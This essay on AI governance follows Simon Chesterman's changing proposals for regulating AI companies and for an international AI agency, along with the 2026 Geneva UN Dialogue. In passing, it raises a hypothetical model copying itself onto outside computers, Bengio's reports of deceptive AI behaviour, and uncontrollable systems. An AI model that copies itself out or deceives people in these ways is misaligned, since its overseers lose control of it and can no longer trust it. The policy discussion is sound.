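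Chesterman was more candid about this system in 2025 than he had been four years earlier. He told APIEx that Singapore "has erred on the side of under-regulation", except on matters such as national security and political stability, where he cited its laws against online falsehoods and on online election advertising. He didn't say which rules the government should add. A law professor at Singapore Management University went further in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Difficult Act to Maintain* (2025), a reply to Harjani. Chesterman's word "erred" suggests a misjudgement, but the professor argued that the light touch is a political and economic choice that helps Singapore attract capital and technology. The professor added that rules for particular sectors may need to harden.

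### From hesitant states to powerful companies

Chesterman has used the same formula about leverage and interest since 2021, but he has changed whom he applies it to. In *We, the Robots?*, the parties with leverage were China and the United States. He added companies in the 2023 article. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the technology companies have the leverage, and their users have the interest but no leverage. He now writes that the most important divide in AI may be public-private, rather than East-West or North-South.

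The working-paper version of *Silicon Sovereigns* is dated May 2025, so the change came before his interview with APIEx that August. When APIEx asked what makes AI harder to regulate than data privacy, he said that profit now drives the technology and that the companies have few other internal constraints.

*Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of three books about earlier technologies, compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. Chesterman concedes that today's companies have less economic and military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. He also describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" when they try to use competition and intellectual property law against these companies. By the Paris meeting in 2025, the AI safety summits that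 began at Bletchley Park in 2023 at times resembled a trade fair.

His remedies have expanded along with his diagnosis. He hopes organised users might influence AI companies as privacy campaigners influenced companies that handle personal data, some of which now advertise their restraint. But he doubts market pressure will be enough, and sees "a strong argument" that companies too big to regulate are simply too big. American regulators have sued several of the largest, with mixed results. Only China has broken any up, in a campaign from 2020 to 2023 that split Alibaba into six entities and cut share values by trillions of dollars. He also raises nationalisation, which Britain used with the East India Company in 1858. He presents it as conceivable but says governments have no appetite for it at present. One of the books under review, *Power and Progress* by the economists Daron Acemoglu and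 Simon Johnson, leaves out public ownership, as he notes.

Breaking up companies would reduce their political influence, but it might not make AI safer. If profit and haste are the problem, as Chesterman argued in 2023, five smaller laboratories racing each other could skip more precautions than a single large one, a possibility he doesn't discuss.

Within weeks he took the argument to a wider audience. He wrote an article on AI regulation and the technology giants for Rest of World, which covers technology outside the West, and in March 2026 he appeared on the podcast Responsible Bytes. The host's summary of *Navigating Power Dynamics in AI Regulation with Simon Chesterman* (Assaad, 2026) lists several of the essay's themes, including organised users and lessons from China's approach, and mentions the "marketing agenda behind AI". By September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was making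 a similar point. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him on an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few corporations and individuals.

Chesterman and Hall wrote in July 2026 that all states, whatever their alignment, are grappling with technology that private companies develop with minimal public oversight. China is hard to reconcile with this claim. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* says there is "little question" that the Communist Party is in command of China's technology companies, and Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* describes an extensive Chinese framework for regulating AI risks. Chesterman's own account of Alibaba also suggests that Chinese technology companies are subject to state control. Chatham House objects more broadly that stories about the power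 of technology companies overlook how far states still shape what those companies can do. Indian authorities, for example, often shut down internet access to head off unrest.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Chesterman's diagnosis is hardest to apply to the United States, where he thinks companies are strongest. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these interventions, which came in the same month as an executive order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

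The episode showed that a government can take a company's best products off the market at short notice. That is strong evidence against the East India Company comparison and against any suggestion that these companies are already too big to regulate. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, better describes the still unresolved situation as a competition between governments and AI companies over who controls access to the most capable models and their use.

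The older half of Chesterman's argument, about governments' interest in regulating, holds up much better. He wrote in 2023 that countries like the United States "act decisively only" when they see AI as a zero-sum arms race. Export controls are a security tool, and Washington also acted on security grounds in its other confrontation with Anthropic, where it used its power to demand fewer limits on AI. In February 2026, as Alais recounts, the Department of War threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use emergency production powers unless it removed two safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons.

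States can act quickly when they think their own power is at stake, and are generally slower when the people at risk are job applicants or lonely teenagers. Singapore's exceptions for security and political stability follow the same pattern. But states don't act only on security grounds. Italy's ban on ChatGPT was about personal data, and China's campaign against its technology companies went well beyond defence.

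Chesterman and Hall published their column five days after Anthropic's models returned and did not mention the episode. It would have complicated their phrase "minimal public oversight" but also given them a good example. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. By the standard Chesterman applies to official decisions, the government had shown that it could control a company but had not explained to the public how it decided to do so.

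## The case for an international AI agency

Chesterman proposes a new global body, the International Artificial Intelligence Agency, to address states' unwillingness to act alone. He has put forward three versions under that name, in 2021, 2023 and 2026, but has changed what the agency would do. In 2021 he wanted it mainly to police a few prohibitions. In 2026 he proposed that it gather evidence and support common standards, and no longer mentioned any prohibitions.

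### The nuclear bargain

Chesterman first made this case in his book and in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021), a working paper that draws on it. He began with a 1946 proposal by the United States, Britain and Canada that an international organisation should control all atomic power, from the ownership of raw materials to the running of power plants. The Soviet Union refused. Seven years later President Eisenhower proposed nearly the opposite approach of sharing the technology widely with states that gave up seeking a bomb. The IAEA grew out of that bargain, which also let the nuclear powers keep their military advantage for the time being.

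Chesterman thought AI might support a similar deal. Most states want help with AI soon, and the leading ones have a longer-term interest in stopping dangerous systems from spreading, because they cannot expect to be the only ones that have them for long. He admitted it was far from clear whether the conditions for such a deal existed.

He wrote that comprehensive global regulation of AI was "unrealistic and probably undesirable", so the agency would concentrate on red lines. One would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control". States had already given up chemical, biological and blinding weapons, and he saw no reason they could not give up these too, provided their rivals did the same. He also discussed the difficulties of regulating such weapons in *Regulating AI and the limits of war*, a 2022 interview on the podcast Law and the Future of War.

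Events since then have been discouraging. In autumn 2023 the UN General Assembly took up its first resolution on autonomous weapons, a non-binding text that stressed the need to understand and address the challenges they pose. India, Russia and three other countries still voted against it, and China, Israel and Turkey were among those that abstained, according to Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*.

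Another red line concerned the gravest danger on Chesterman's list, AI systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. He thought the most states could realistically do was accept the principle of human control, periodically review progress towards general AI, and reconsider whether to limit research. This red line would therefore have become a ban only if the reviews led to one.

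He also wanted states to stop the deployment of systems that can't be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer. He compared this to the transponders that identify aircraft. A register of every AI system would be unworkable, so he suggested that systems could carry a digital signature in their code. Sophisticated actors would get around the signatures, and he conceded that finding the people behind a rogue system might be impossible.

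He again took the IAEA as his model for enforcement. It was a modest organisation, with about 2,500 staff, a budget of $700 million and no enforcement powers of its own. In extreme cases it relied on the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, and which had drawn on the agency's expertise over North Korea, Iraq and Iran. An AI agency would likewise be a small expert body that shared information about rogue systems and coordinated the response to emergencies. The Council could step in if an emergency threatened international peace.

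This arrangement could not have been used against the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI, because each can veto action by the Council. Chesterman knew that special privileges for powerful countries were a problem. He recalled that after smallpox was eradicated, the United States and Russia kept stocks of the virus while everyone else's were destroyed, officially because their laboratories were the most secure. He offered this as an example of how institutions accommodate great powers, but didn't work out what form this would take for AI.

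### His own list of weaknesses

Chesterman's slides for *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a talk that April for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, don't mention an agency. They list red lines as one of three aims of regulation, along with managing risks and keeping public decisions legitimate. The discussant, Shivi Anand of the technology company Grab, wrote afterwards in *AI and Robotics* that Southeast Asian countries would largely be rule-takers and so needed a minimum global standard to keep the most dangerous uses of AI under human control. Anand presents this as an insight from the panel and doesn't attribute it to Chesterman.

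By October 2023, Sam Altman and the UN Secretary-General had both endorsed the idea of such an agency, as Chesterman noted in his Just Security article. He then explained why it might not work. Nuclear energy involves a well-defined set of processes and particular materials, whereas "AI" is a loose term for something with countless uses. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons may be neither.

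Chesterman had made both admissions in almost the same words in 2021. His remark that there was "no comparably visceral evidence" of AI's destructive power also comes from the 2021 paper, written before ChatGPT existed, so the fact that he repeated it in 2023 is weak evidence that he had looked at the question again.

In 2023, Chesterman added a problem he called perhaps the greatest of all. International organisations are built for states and often strongly oppose direct participation by companies. He doubted that much progress would be made if companies dominated AI but had no seat in these organisations. He saw two solutions: "broaden the table or shrink the companies". The World Economic Forum was trying the first with its AI alliance. Breaking up the companies would fit existing international bodies better, because states would again be the main actors, but he expected Washington and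 Brussels to balk at the cost.

These weaknesses affect some red lines more than others. An inspector has little chance of finding the software for a small autonomous drone, but could check the large computing facilities that frontier AI requires. Chesterman discussed inspecting hardware in the same article but did not connect it to the agency.

The UN Advisory Body was more cautious in 2024. Its report said that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Amandeep Singh Gill, a member of the body and the Secretary-General's technology envoy, added that this was "not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

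In 2024, the body listed uncontrollable AI, untraceable systems and signs of superintelligence as developments that could lead it to change its position and consider an agency. In Chesterman's 2021 paper, an agency would prohibit uncontrollable and untraceable systems.

### What the 2026 agency would do

In their July 2026 column, Chesterman and Hall ask for a blueprint for an agency that would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents. It would also help governments build the capacity to regulate, and give them a trusted place to share information about the risks of frontier AI. They write that it would not be a world government for AI, "nor would it license every model". That wording doesn't rule out licensing a few of the most dangerous models, but they don't say it should.

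The new version avoids several difficulties that Chesterman himself had raised. A body that compares test results doesn't need a perfect definition of AI or inspectors who can find hidden weapons. It can include companies, which he and Hall want to take part in the discussion but not run it. It could also build on the shared methods of measurement that a network of national AI institutes is already developing. Most governments lack such an institute and would benefit from a global one.

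The 2026 column leaves out the bargain Chesterman proposed in 2021, under which states would have received help with AI in return for a promise not to weaponise it. The column proposes the help without the promise, and doesn't mention red lines, autonomous weapons or the Security Council. A newspaper column has less room than a thirty-page paper, so these omissions don't prove that Chesterman has abandoned the prohibitions. But enforcing them was the main reason he gave in 2021 for having an agency.

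The loss is clearest in incident reporting. Suppose a company wants to conceal that one of its models has copied itself onto outside computers. With the powers described in the column, an agency could set common standards for what a report should contain, but it could not require the company to file one. Chesterman anticipated this problem in 2021, when he warned that a state would be slow to raise the alarm about an uncontrollable system if it thought it would not be identified as the source, as Moscow was slow after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Chesterman and Hall also write that voluntary commitments "cannot substitute for public authority", but the agency they propose would have no authority over anyone.

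The IAEA's history provides the best defence of the lighter design. Its safety standards were never binding, but governments relied on them when writing national laws, and after Chernobyl states turned some of this soft law into treaties. Common standards for testing AI could become law in the same way. National regulators would then enforce them, as Chesterman has always thought they must for most rules.

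Nabil, an American policy analyst, opposes any single AI agency. He was responding to calls for one by Guterres, Altman and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, not to Chesterman. He sees autonomous weapons, facial recognition and the needs of poorer economies as problems of arms control, human rights and development, which existing UN bodies should handle separately. He argues that an agency without a specific mandate would struggle to get a divided membership to agree on anything.

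In 2021, Chesterman thought existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union could help set norms, but that giving them operational control would alarm governments and companies, as earlier proposals to let the union run parts of the internet had done. In 2026, he and Hall described the UN's present arrangements as only a beginning and complained that national rules were diverging.

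Nabil's complaint about mandates fits the 2026 version better than the 2021 one, which had a short list of prohibitions. But the two sides have moved closer on substance. Nabil wants the UN to provide voluntary frameworks, technical standards and expert help for developing countries, and the 2026 agency would do much of this. They now disagree mainly about whether these jobs need a new institution.

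### Altman's club and theirs

Altman's "simple framework", proposed in the Financial Times four days before the column appeared, would be a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. Chesterman and Hall mainly object that it left out the UN. They argue that the UN, though slow, gives every country a seat, including those that will only ever use AI built elsewhere. The framework was also lighter than the IAEA-like agency Altman had supported in 2023.

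They argue that a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies should start the work and build legitimacy over time, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". They suggest that Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland could lead, along with India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the Gulf states.

The 2026 coalition is open to the criticism they make of Altman. Most of the countries on the list are rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. In 2021 Chesterman himself objected to plans to begin with something small and informal, which he said lacked both enforcement power and the ambition to include everyone. He was also critical of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, because it seemed designed to exclude China. Unlike Altman's forum, the 2026 coalition aims to become universal and would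 not be led by the government that hosts most of the leading companies. But as in Altman's forum, countries outside it would have no vote at the start.

The choice of partners may also help explain the missing red lines. India, one of the largest countries on the list, voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, so a coalition that began with a ban on those weapons could lose India immediately.

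On 23 September, Altman addressed the UN Security Council along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, and warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Hendrix reports. The speech makes him look less indifferent to the UN than his article had, though addressing the Council is not the same as offering to accept its authority.

### Whether a crisis has to come first

In 2023 Chesterman saw two ways to get meaningful governance. Governments and companies could rethink their incentives, or everyone could wait for a crisis that made the need obvious. He had little confidence in the first. In 2026 he and Hall rejected waiting. They wrote that "we will already have failed" if serious international institutions come only after the first AI crisis, which might be a cyberattack, a financial shock or a biological incident.

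They support this by saying that guardrails almost always cost less than repairing the damage. That is a reason for governments to act early, but it doesn't show that they will. In most of Chesterman's own examples, states acted after the damage had begun. They negotiated the UN Charter during the Second World War, founded the IAEA after Hiroshima, and agreed to report nuclear accidents after Chernobyl.

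Chesterman's one good example of early action is a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where more than a hundred biologists agreed on limits for gene-splicing experiments. Many countries soon wrote the limits into law or funding rules. He says this would be hard to repeat with AI because almost all of those biologists worked for public institutions and could expect their colleagues to respect a pause, whereas AI researchers are far more numerous and work for competing companies.

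Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. The main obstacle is the rivalry between the United States and China. Washington can regulate its own companies, so it gains little from a treaty that constrains them. Beijing cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Chatham House therefore considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both at present.

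Chesterman and Hall answer this kind of argument by saying that the two powers will be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to block the process at the start. They also deny that the rivalry is the main problem, because they consider the public-private divide more important. Their first point works for the agency they describe, which can publish standards without access to anyone's secret model weights. It would not work for the 2021 agency, because a ban on uncontainable AI that did not bind the United States or China would leave out the countries most likely to build it.

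Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, is more pessimistic about the coalition. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that attempts to build institutions in advance have already stalled. Britain's series of AI safety summits lost its focus as other governments took an interest, and the French removed safety from the centre of the agenda. Treaties also take years, during which governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for. A negotiation that starts with deepfakes and jobs may end with weapons, and ministers will then reopen whatever their officials had settled. Leicht thinks middle powers lack both the leverage and the expertise to push the process along, and that they fear losing access to American chips and models.

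Chesterman does not appear to have answered Leicht directly. He and Hall simply assert that middle powers have "both the interest and the capacity" to build momentum. There is some evidence of their interest. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) found in October that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate. Their capacity is more doubtful. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure guardrails against loss of control, but says it needs the United States and China on board.

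The UN report that Chesterman helped to research describes one source of leverage. In civil aviation, countries enforce international safety standards by restricting access to their markets. Japan, India, Germany and the rest of the coalition could similarly refuse AI products that failed a common test. Companies would find it hard to give up such large markets, although the coalition would risk American retaliation. Chesterman and Hall do not propose this, but without something like it their standards would depend on goodwill.

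Leicht advises preparing for the crisis instead of trying to get ahead of it, by writing short, separate proposals that exhausted leaders could adopt at an emergency summit. The 2026 agency is closer to this advice than it first appears, because a body that already had incident records, tested measurement methods and knowledgeable officials from many countries would be very useful at such a summit. It is much less likely to prevent the crisis, since it would have no power to stop anyone.

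### What Geneva produced

Chesterman and Hall timed their column for the opening of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue and a new scientific panel both follow recommendations from the Advisory Body in 2024. More than 3,000 people took part in the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

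The panel of 40 experts had released a preliminary report on 1 July that described much the same trap as the Collingridge dilemma. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio, the panel's co-chair, cites growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and says that scientists cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm. His warning comes close to describing the "uncontrollable" systems that the Advisory Body had named as a reason to reconsider an agency. Chesterman and Hall could have argued that this condition was now met, but they did not mention it.

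The meeting itself did not move towards an agency. Guterres called for a global governance mechanism at the opening, as Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports. The co-chairs' summary, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out, found four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity to use it.
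- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

The point about capacity supports one part of the 2026 proposal, and the last point gives the UN the convening role that Altman's article had left out. None of the four points is a red line, although civil society groups had asked for several, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, including bans on lethal-force AI, social scoring and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first, although the Advisory Body had recommended two a year.
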